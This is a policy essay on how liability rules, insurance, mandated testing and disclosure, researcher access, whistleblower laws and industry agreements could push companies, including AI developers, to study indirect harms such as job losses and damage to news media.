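Under strict liability, the company profits most if it pays for the research, but under negligence it profits most if it skips the research and launches everywhere, leaving outsiders with $60 million of harm. Doing the research under negligence would reduce its profit by $25 million, because a court would expect the company to use the fix once it existed.

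Strict liability looks good here partly because the example leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. If that benefit is large, charging the company for all the harm could stop a useful service. Strict liability also does not guarantee the right amount of research, as Polinsky and Shavell's disclosure model showed.

Courts could improve negligence law by treating a company's failure to research risks as careless. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) explains that American law already assumes a seller knows whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. But Trout points out that in practice courts tend to compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If no company in the industry studies a risk, skipping the study doesn't look careless.

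### When nobody can prove the cause

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a company was careless, but they still have to prove that its product hurt them. Lin writes that in cases about toxic substances, they must show both that the substance can cause their illness and that it did. Courts often want evidence that exposure doubled their risk.

Suppose 100 people in a town would get an illness anyway, and a chemical adds 50 more cases. The chemical caused only a third of the 150 illnesses, and nobody can tell which ones, so each patient would probably lose in court. The company would then pay nothing for the 50 illnesses it caused. If the chemical added 110 cases instead, all 210 patients might win, and the company would pay for nearly twice the harm it did. Companies are more likely to escape liability when there are several causes. If three companies' chemicals each added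 50 cases, together they would cause 60 per cent of the illnesses, but each would cause only 20 per cent, so all three might pay nothing.

Indirect harms are hard to sue over because they usually have several causes, the losses may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and the company may have closed by the time the losses appear. Victims who sue for negligence would also have to show that a reasonable study would have found the harm in time. Under American law, nobody can sue a company merely for failing to test, so the duty to test has little force until somebody falls ill and can prove the cause.

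### Proposals to get companies to investigate

Liability can even discourage research, as it seems to have done among American chemical makers. Legal scholars have proposed several remedies, some requiring research and others rewarding it.

In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argues that courts should make companies disclose what they know and investigate widespread harms they have deliberately avoided studying. The proposal builds on fellow legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could order a company to pay for the missing research. Victims would then not have to prove what caused a harm before anyone had studied it.

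An order to pay for a study is a weak threat by itself, though. If a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a court will later make it run a $5 million study, waiting has an expected cost of $1 million, while testing now costs $5 million. The order would need to come with a penalty, or with damages if the study found harm. Somebody would also have to stop the company from designing the study to find nothing. Wagner describes a "playbook" of strategies that companies have used to manipulate research, particularly in biomedicine.

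Lin argues that releasing an untested chemical should count as a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the right to clean air. Governments could then act before anyone can prove an injury, and a court could order the manufacturer to test the chemical. Courts have long treated mere danger as a public nuisance, for example when somebody stored explosives in a city or kept a pond where malarial mosquitoes bred.

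Lin accepts that this would go beyond existing precedents. Untested chemicals as a group probably do serious harm, but any one of them may be harmless. Many courts also require the defendant to control whatever is causing the nuisance. That requirement defeated most nuisance lawsuits against makers of handguns and lead paint, because they had already sold the products. It seems less of an obstacle to lawsuits over testing, because a company can still test a chemical after selling it.

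Extending the idea to social media would be harder. Lin cites another law professor, Donald Gifford, who distinguishes public rights from the public interest. It is in the public interest for people to have good medical care, for instance, but they have no common-law right to it. A court might well decide that they have no such right to good newspapers either.

Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, proposes reducing liability for companies that test nanomaterials, which may get past the body's barriers into the brain or lungs. Manufacturers would receive limited protection from lawsuits if they studied the risks of their products before and after putting them on sale. The government would oversee the studies, and the public would have access to the key results. Every manufacturer would have to carry liability insurance, with a subsidy for those that tested. The protection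 would not cover a company that learned of a harm and then failed to act properly.

That exclusion limits what the proposal can achieve. The firm in the earlier example refused a free study because bad news would have led it to spend $100 million on a fix, and Dana's protection would not change that decision. If the protection also covered known harms, the firm would accept the study but have no reason to pay for the fix. The proposal should work better for a company that mainly fears claims over products it has already sold. Dana also discusses the objection that manufacturers, who know much more than regulators, might get protection in return for weak tests. Publishing the methods and results would help other scientists notice weak tests.

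Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) deals with harms so large that no company could pay for them. Weil proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe. If there were 100 such near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, adding $1 billion to the damages for each near miss would make developers pay for the catastrophe before it happened, when they could still pay.

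However, nobody knows the real ratio of near misses to catastrophes. If there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, the right addition would be $100 million. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. If each near miss did $10 million of harm, a $1 billion punitive award would be 100 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of even ten times the loss would be constitutional. The proposal also works only if a smaller harm reaches court first, which may never happen when the harm is a slow decline in the quality of news.

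### Effects on innovation

Opponents of wider liability worry that it stops companies from developing useful products, and medical implants are their best example. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* explains the 35 per cent fall in implant patents that Gans cited. In 1990 Vitek, the leading jaw implant maker, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then brought more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had only supplied a polymer.

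DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of polymer suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mostly for fear of lawsuits. This also affected makers of pacemakers and heart valves, which had nothing to do with the faulty jaw implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared implants with other medical devices, whose makers could still buy the materials. They found 35 per cent fewer implant patents than they would have expected if implants had kept pace with those devices.

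One possible answer to the judgment-proof problem is to make a rich supplier pay for harm when its customer can't. This works if the supplier can tell safe customers from dangerous ones and charge the dangerous ones more. DuPont could not easily do this with implant makers, and selling to them earned it too little to justify the risk. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to thousands of small businesses could also struggle to judge how safely each one uses it.

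Other studies found that liability encouraged innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that among large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, those facing more liability invested more in product research unless their insurance costs were exceptionally high. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that companies patented fewer medical devices in states that had limited doctors' malpractice liability, probably because doctors there had less need for equipment that helps them avoid mistakes. Brookings suggests that liability is most likely to deter innovation when damages are exceptionally high, safer designs are unavailable or too expensive, or court decisions are hard to predict.

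Companies sometimes make products safer even when they aren't liable. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The hospital had set up the scanner wrongly, and courts cleared the manufacturers in this and similar cases. But the accidents attracted heavy press coverage, and patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled between 2005–09 and 2010–15, relative to those for other parts of the technology. Manufacturers also revived a long-abandoned way of constructing images that could cut doses by as much as 80 to 90 per cent.

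Publicity worked here because hospitals buy the scanners and could ask for ones that used less radiation. People harmed indirectly by a product usually can't do this.

### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance gives a company less reason to prevent accidents, because the insurer will pay for them. Economists call this moral hazard. But the insurer then has a reason to make the company careful. Trout examines when insurers reduce harm overall, despite moral hazard.

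In the earlier judgment-proof example, a firm under strict liability refused a $40 million precaution that would have halved the chance of a $2 billion accident. Suppose the law now requires the firm to insure against the whole loss, and the premium equals the expected damages. If the insurer can verify the precaution, taking it cuts the premium from $200 million to $100 million, so the firm takes it. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays at $200 million either way, so the firm gains nothing from the precaution and has even less reason to take it than when it was uninsured.

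Good insurers inspect the companies they cover. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power stations and bases its premiums partly on the results. Insurers can also refuse cover to companies that don't take basic precautions, or exclude particular dangers from a policy. An exclusion leaves the company to bear the risk itself, which is little deterrent if it could never pay for the damage. Some insurers also do safety research. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did.

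The evidence that insurance reduces harm is mixed. In one American study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them, and they became a further 30 per cent safer when monitored. Pollution insurance seems to reduce large accidents such as oil spills, but sometimes worsens frequent, minor pollution. Trout thinks this is because insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones.

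An insurer wants to pay out less, and preventing harm is only one way to do that. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help customers keep damaging information out of court. Employment insurers have concentrated on teaching companies to avoid lawsuits rather than to treat staff well. An insurer could similarly advise a company not to study its product's harms. Trout thinks clear, strict liability reduces this problem because it leaves lawyers less to argue about, though they could still argue about what caused the harm.

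Delay is also a problem for insurers. People who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought claims decades later. By then, raising a company's premium could no longer change what it had done, and some of the companies had closed. Underwriters, who set the terms of policies, may also charge too little for distant risks because their successors will handle the claims.

Insurers also have to think of a danger before they can price it. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not realised how exposed they were and suffered heavy losses. Insurers may therefore be better at managing harms that somebody has already identified than at discovering new ones.

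### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout concludes that insurance could make the development of the most advanced AI considerably safer, but probably won't unless governments intervene. Start-ups might be unable to pay for a disaster, but this is not the main problem for the largest companies. Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each in 2025, while a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. Trout worries more that developers are racing, that rivals can use one another's safety research without paying for it, and that overconfident founders underestimate rare disasters. Existing insurance policies won't help much, because they almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

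Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance, but argues that a badly designed requirement would achieve little:

| | Weak requirement | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few leading developers |
| Against what | A wide range of mostly small harms | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
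| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers, but not a developer's own subsidiary |

Ordinary insurers would probably not offer this much cover. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they did not, the government could force the insurance industry to set up a joint insurer, which would probably charge more. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. They would also share the benefits of any safety research the mutual paid for, and could lend the mutual engineers who understand the technology.

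The model is the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The insurer now uses the inspections when it sets premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself, though a federal regulator that could revoke licences backed it up. The companies also acted only after a disaster. A 1975 change in the law had already made them share the cost of major accidents, but they would have had to pay only after an accident happened.

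The nuclear industry's shared reputation gave its members a reason to police one another, but also to keep bad news quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and they did. AI developers in a mutual insurer could have the same mixed motives, especially about a harm that all their products cause.

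Premiums would also be hard to set, because there have been few AI disasters to base them on. Trout accepts that they might have to depend on crude measures such as a developer's size and where customers use its products. Such premiums would discourage developers from expanding too fast, but would not reward the more careful ones. A successful mutual might also give governments less reason to build their own expertise.

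### Harms without a claimant

Insurers mostly respond to the harms that courts hold developers liable for. If nobody can sue a developer over a harm, the developer's liability insurer will never have to pay for it. Trout gives the decline of American newsrooms as an example, and asks "who should be accused of what tort" when changing business models, online advertising and social media algorithms all contributed.

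Some indirect harms give the people affected no legal claim, even if they can prove what caused the harm. A translator who loses a job to an AI system might be able to name the system, its developer and the date of the employer's decision, but would normally have no claim against the developer, because selling an employer a cheaper way to do the work is not a legal wrong.

Such harms could be very large. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They estimated that, even with practical safety measures, each of five risks had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. These included the concentration of power and, counted as one risk, inequality and unemployment.

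These figures are averages of opinions, and the study's definition of catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output. The experts also judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Liability is supposed to narrow the gap between those who are vulnerable and those who are responsible, but it can't do so for people who have lost their jobs and have nobody to sue. Their losses would not raise a developer's premium either, so even a mutual insurer that inspected its members every month would have no financial reason to look for such losses.

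## Duties to test, outside investigators and protected reporting

A government can order a company to look for harms that nobody can sue over, or arrange for someone else to look. Requiring companies to publish what they know about their products, the obvious first step, can leave everyone knowing less.

### Why a duty to disclose needs a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell's model showed how a duty to publish can discourage testing, an effect that Matthews and Postlewaite had described in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Dahm, González and Porteiro found in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (2018) that tougher enforcement makes companies hide fewer bad results but also search for less information.

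Suppose a test costs $5 million and is equally likely to bring good or bad news. Publishing good news would add $30 million to the company's profits, and publishing bad news would reduce them by $40 million. If the company hides bad news, the regulator has a 40 per cent chance of catching it. With a fine of $20 million, hiding bad news costs $8 million on average, so the test adds $6 million to expected profits. With a fine of $60 million, hiding bad news costs $24 million on average, and the test lowers expected profits by $2 million. The company therefore stops testing, and the public no longer gets the good news it would have published.

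If the law also requires the test, a high fine leads the company to publish bad results. At $120 million, the expected fine for hiding them is $48 million, which is more than the $40 million the company loses by publishing. This example assumes that buyers' opinion of silent companies stays the same. In Dahm and colleagues' full model, buyers trust a silent company more when they know inspectors are good at finding hidden results, which gives the company another reason not to test. In one of their examples, society does best with enforcement weak enough to leave some results hidden.

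Polinsky and Shavell point out that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should require disclosure too. Existing duties to test are much narrower. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. Regulators could write these rules because they already knew that brakes fail and mattresses burn. They would struggle to specify a test for how newspaper publishers will respond to a social media feed. For indirect harms, the law therefore needs either a more general duty to investigate or investigators from outside the company.

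### Requiring companies to keep records

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that companies tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep some. It quotes published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design problem could later help an opposing lawyer. It also cites a 1981 California case in which Ford's internal communications about risk counted against the company.

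Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about the process they must follow. A lack of evidence can justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on some use of a model, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind, such as a duty to assess risks, because those rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 rules of the second kind, including outside risk assessments, reports on a model's effects after release and protection for whistleblowers. Another of the 15 would let courts compare a developer's records with those of its rivals, but none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had adopted it by February 2025.

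The argument about records is partly convincing. If every developer must keep a file on a risk, an empty file becomes suspicious. However, legal advice and one court case are evidence of a motive, and don't show how often companies act on it. Comparing rivals' records also wouldn't expose a risk that all of them ignore. A company can also meet a duty to keep records by writing vaguely, as Meta's lawyers encouraged its researchers to do.

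Casper and colleagues expect such rules to impose little burden. This is plausible for registering a model with the government, but less so for studying how the model affects employment, which might take years. They also warn that AI research favours effects that are easy to measure, and required records could easily have the same bias.

### Technology assessment for lawmakers

A government can avoid the company's incentives by doing the research itself. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give lawmakers early warning of technology's good and bad effects. Its remit covered effects on society and the natural environment, so it included indirect harm. Congressional committees requested most of its studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years.

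Taxpayers funded the Office of Technology Assessment, so no company could cancel a study it disliked, but Congress closed the office in 1995. A new Republican majority wanted to cut spending on Congress's own staff, and critics complained that the office worked too slowly and duplicated what others did. Its budget was only about $22 million a year, so closing it saved very little. It may have lacked a strong defender in Congress because it was only mildly useful to each lawmaker.

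The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now carries out some technology assessments. Like its predecessor, it can advise lawmakers but can't make a company change a product. It also starts with less information about a product than the developer has, especially before the product is released.

### A fixed share of the research budget

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set aside part of its budget to study its ethical, legal and social implications. The US National Institutes of Health started with about 3 per cent of its genome funding and later raised this to 5 per cent, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. Nobody had to prove that a harm was likely before the money became available, and this funding grew with the project.

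Much of the work was about second-order risks. Researchers asked, for example, what insurers and employers would do with people's genetic test results, at a time when few people had any. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information, though the ban did not cover life insurance. It is hard to know how much the research contributed, because patients' groups and scientists had also campaigned for the law.

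The programme's main weakness was that nobody had to act on its findings. A working group that was supposed to connect the research with policy closed in 1997. The researchers also relied on grants from the agency whose project they were studying, which could have made them reluctant to criticise it.

A company could copy the arrangement. If it spent $10 billion a year on developing AI and reserved 1 per cent of that for studying AI's effects on society, it could pay for twenty $5 million studies a year. Outsiders would need to choose the studies, because the company might otherwise spend the whole $100 million on measuring how much users like the product.

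### Risk reports under EU platform law

*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), better known as the Digital Services Act, imposes the broadest duty to investigate now in force. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, including media freedom and pluralism.

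A social media feed that makes newspapers worse could therefore fall within the law, even if the newspapers' readers have never used it. The Act also lists effects on elections, public debate, public health and mental well-being, but not unemployment. That omission matters more now that the Act applies to an AI company. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026.

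In practice, the reports seem to cover less than the law does. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) traces four topics through this year's filings: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. These topics mostly concern direct harms or misuse. The reports do respond to new problems. Google, for example, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But X, which the Commission is investigating over sexual images made with its own Grok chatbot, treated such images mostly as a problem coming from elsewhere.

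Companies also assess their own safeguards. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) reports that Meta rated the risk of child sexual abuse material on Facebook at level 5 before its safeguards and level 2 after them. Other platforms use scales with three or four levels, and Google uses none, so the companies' assessments are difficult to compare. Watolla found that the first annual overview by the EU's board of national regulators summarised the companies' reports without testing whether their safeguards worked.

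The Commission has begun to object to weak assessments. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements. Meta had identified this risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over four annual reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. In July the EU had also preliminarily found against Meta over addictive design, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. Both cases concern direct harm to users.

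### Access for outside researchers

The Digital Services Act also lets independent researchers study these risks with the platforms' own data. They can use publicly available data if they disclose their funding and are independent of commercial interests (European Commission, 2025). They must apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public. Detailed rules for these applications came into force on 29 October 2025.

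This avoids several of the problems with internal research. Academics choose the question and must publish their results. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its security or trade secrets, but it can't suppress the findings.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes serious legal, technical and organisational barriers. Platforms and researchers also disagree about what counts as data. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take the word to mean only anonymous totals in ready-made sets. Such totals might show that people click on fewer news stories, but not which ranking changes caused the drop. In July 2026 the Commission gave X six months to carry out a plan for meeting its transparency and researcher access duties, according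 to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

Researchers with access to data still need funding, and they can't make a platform run an experiment. To study newspapers, they would also need information that the Act does not require publishers to share.

### What AI laws require

Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, as Bengio and colleagues noted, but the EU and California now impose legal duties on the largest developers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, including foreseeable harm to society as a whole. The code of practice that developers can use to show compliance is more specific about four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks to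 society, but have more freedom to decide which to assess fully.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a kind listed in the law, so a million people losing their jobs over five years would not qualify.

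| Law | Does it reach indirect harm? |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yes, including harm to the media and elections, but it doesn't list job losses |
| EU AI Act | Partly, because the definition is broad but the code concentrates on four dangers |
| SB 53 | Hardly at all |

These laws leave most of the method to the companies. The EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts don't agree on what it is. The paper's list of problems to solve includes no questions specific to job losses. SB 53 makes developers assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send the state quarterly summaries. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify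 what information about those models to disclose.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a fifth of what the study in the earlier example would cost ($5 million). Bad publicity may worry a large developer more than the fine.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives legal protection to those who test or report in good faith. The best-known example is in American aviation, where NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation, though not for crimes or accidents.

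Chemical companies have responded to a similar offer. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency capped the penalties for companies that handed over studies they should already have reported. It received more than 10,000 studies, which is good evidence that companies had withheld information because they feared punishment. But companies could hand over only research they had already done.

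AI has less of this kind of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observed that the main public database of AI incidents recorded tangible harms but not near misses or anticipated risks. It proposed that developers receive safety information from their rivals only if they contribute their own. That gives developers a reason to take part even without a legal duty, but it works best for problems they all want to solve, such as hackers misusing their models, and may not work for evidence that none of them wants, such as evidence that AI lowers wages.

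Like Dana's proposed protection for makers of nanomaterials, a safe harbour would also do little to persuade a firm to run a study it avoids because bad results would mean paying for an expensive fix. Such a firm would probably still refuse unless the law required the study.

### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws are meant to stop a company from suppressing what its staff already know. SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

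California's protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It would not protect an economist who found that a model was destroying jobs, and that finding would not count as a catastrophic danger either. The law also leaves independent evaluators such as METR off its list of recipients for protected reports. One of OpenAI's disputed dismissals centred on a safety researcher's contact with METR.

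Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many indirect harms are legal. Haugen took Facebook's research to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to protect investors. A complaint there has to be about a company misleading its shareholders, even if the whistleblower is mainly worried about teenagers.

Whistleblower protection can also discourage companies from doing research. Dahm and colleagues treat whistleblowing as one way hidden results come out. In their model, companies hide less when detection is more likely, but they often test less too. Whistleblower protection therefore works better alongside a duty to test.

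### Who chooses, who pays and who can suppress the result

| Design | Who chooses what to study | Who pays | Who can suppress the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress | Taxpayers | Congress, by ending the funding |
| Genome project's reserved share | Researchers, if the funder approves | The project | Nobody directly, but the funder controls future grants |
| EU platform risk reports | The company, within the law's list | The company | The company, by not measuring something or by removing confidential details |
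| EU researcher access | Researchers, within the law's list | Researchers' own funders | Nobody, once they have the data |
| SB 53 assessments | The company, for catastrophic risks | The company | The company, by leaving details out of its summaries |
| Safe harbours | Whoever notices a problem | Usually the government | Whoever decides not to report |
| Whistleblower protection | Nobody, because it covers only existing knowledge | The employee, if protection fails | The company, if staff are still afraid |

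The designs that give the company the most control are also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork alone. Suppose a company can meet its duty with either a $5 million study or a $200,000 report that repeats last year's, and expects no benefit from the study itself. If the fine for an inadequate report is $20 million, the cheap report is the better financial choice unless the regulator has at least a 24 per cent chance of rejecting it. A regulator with few staff and hundreds of long documents to read may not reject inadequate reports that often.

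Capture, where an overseer comes to serve the people it oversees, is a different problem. Platforms choose and pay the auditors who check their compliance with the Digital Services Act, so auditors have a commercial reason to be lenient, like the car inspection stations in Chile. But auditors aren't always lenient. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks, so an honest audit achieves little unless a regulator acts on it.

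One way to reduce both problems is to make companies pay for research but have an independent panel choose which studies to fund. Large platforms already pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them. A levy of 0.1 per cent on Meta's 2025 revenue would raise about $200 million, enough for forty $5 million studies. Academics on the panel might still prefer projects that were sure to produce a publication. They would need to accept that many of the forty studies would find nothing, and that some of the most useful might take longer than the companies' yearly reporting cycle.

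## Rules for all competitors and promises by single companies

A levy on every large platform doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. A company that paid for forty studies on its own, or held back a product until it had the results, might lose customers to rivals that did neither.

### Why a common rule makes care cheaper

Suppose three companies are about to launch similar social media feeds, and each could first try its feed in a few regions. A trial costs a company $15 million, including revenue lost by waiting, and the results would save that company $20 million in lawsuits and lost users. But if only one company runs a trial, it also loses $40 million of business to the other two. No company will give up $55 million to save $20 million. If a common rule makes all three run trials, none of them loses business to the others, and each ends up $5 million better off.

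Microsoft asked for roughly this kind of rule in 2018. It warned that people could use facial recognition to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and called for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing these risks, as Askell and colleagues describe.

If the harm instead fell mostly on newspaper readers, the results would save each company only $1 million. The rule would still remove the $40 million penalty for acting alone, but each company would spend $15 million to save $1 million, so all three would have reason to lobby against it. Companies are therefore likely to support common rules against dangers that would hurt them and to resist common rules against indirect harm, so a government would have to impose the second kind.

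### Five factors that help rivals cooperate

Rivals sometimes cooperate without a law requiring it. Askell and colleagues define cooperation as developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will do the same, and they name five factors that make cooperation more likely. The examples in the table apply these factors to the three feeds.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies expect one another to cooperate | Outside inspectors confirm that all three trials are running |
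| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | Advertisers spend more on all three feeds after successful trials |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | Users have years of posts on its existing service, so few leave during the trial |
| Low advantage | A company that cheats gains little | Rivals can copy an early feed within weeks |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | Without trials, a scandal is likely to bring strict limits on all three |

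Companies and others can strengthen some of these factors. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet ethical and safety standards. Their analysis treats companies as if they cared only about profit. They doubt that this is true, and warn that treating companies this way can lead them to behave this way. For example, a company that expects its rivals to cut corners has more reason to do so first.

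For indirect harm, the shared upside and downside are usually small because the companies don't suffer much of the harm themselves. High trust would not help much, since a company can trust its rivals completely and still see no reason for any of them to run the trial.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power companies had several of these factors in their favour after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the industry's fear that an accident at any plant could ruin every company. The public did not distinguish much between reactor owners, so a company could not protect its reputation just by running its own plants carefully. Most of the companies were also local monopolies, so one that shut a reactor for repairs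 or told the others about a mistake did not lose customers to them.

Peer pressure still had limits. In 1987 the federal regulator ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years, but too little had changed. After the shutdown, it took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's most senior executives left in 1988. The threat of embarrassment before other power companies seems to have worked much better once a regulator had closed the plant.

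AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since a serious failure at one could bring new laws for all. But they compete for the same customers, so a developer that takes precautions alone has more to lose than a power company did, and one that skips them has more to gain. Shared reputation also works best against conspicuous accidents. A gradual decline in the quality of news probably wouldn't cause a sudden backlash against the whole AI industry.

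### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan estimates how much is lost when a limit binds only one of three racing developers and the other two can change their own pace in response. Without any limit, each developer would spend half its computing power on research and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if only one is restrained | Risk if all three follow the limit |
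|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 46 per cent | 68 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 44 per cent | 65 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 0.06 per cent | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 6 per cent |

A developer that adopts a limit alone achieves only 27 to 30 per cent of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring as a common rule. In the most extreme case, the rivals slow down noticeably, but this only lowers the risk from about 61 per cent to 57. Most of the benefit comes from the restrained developer's own absence from the race.

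One developer's restraint can make its rivals speed up. With three developers, Gan finds that a small slowdown by one makes the others slow too only if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep without winning it. With five developers, the prize must be worth more than 15 times as much. A small slowdown is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up in an industry with many developers.

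In the model, a joint promise to slow down would not hold without enforcement. At the pace that is best for the three developers together, another month's delay reduces the danger by about a thirtieth of the reduction a racing developer would demand before it would wait. Each developer would gain by breaking the promise, especially if it could do so secretly.

These figures depend on the same invented inputs as Gan's analysis of why developers race. The ranking is more believable than the percentages because it depends mainly on the assumptions that a catastrophe at any developer hurts them all and that a head start helps win the prize.

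### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI. The accord's text, much of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

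1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

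The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the accord has no penalties and doesn't require them to publish audit results. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

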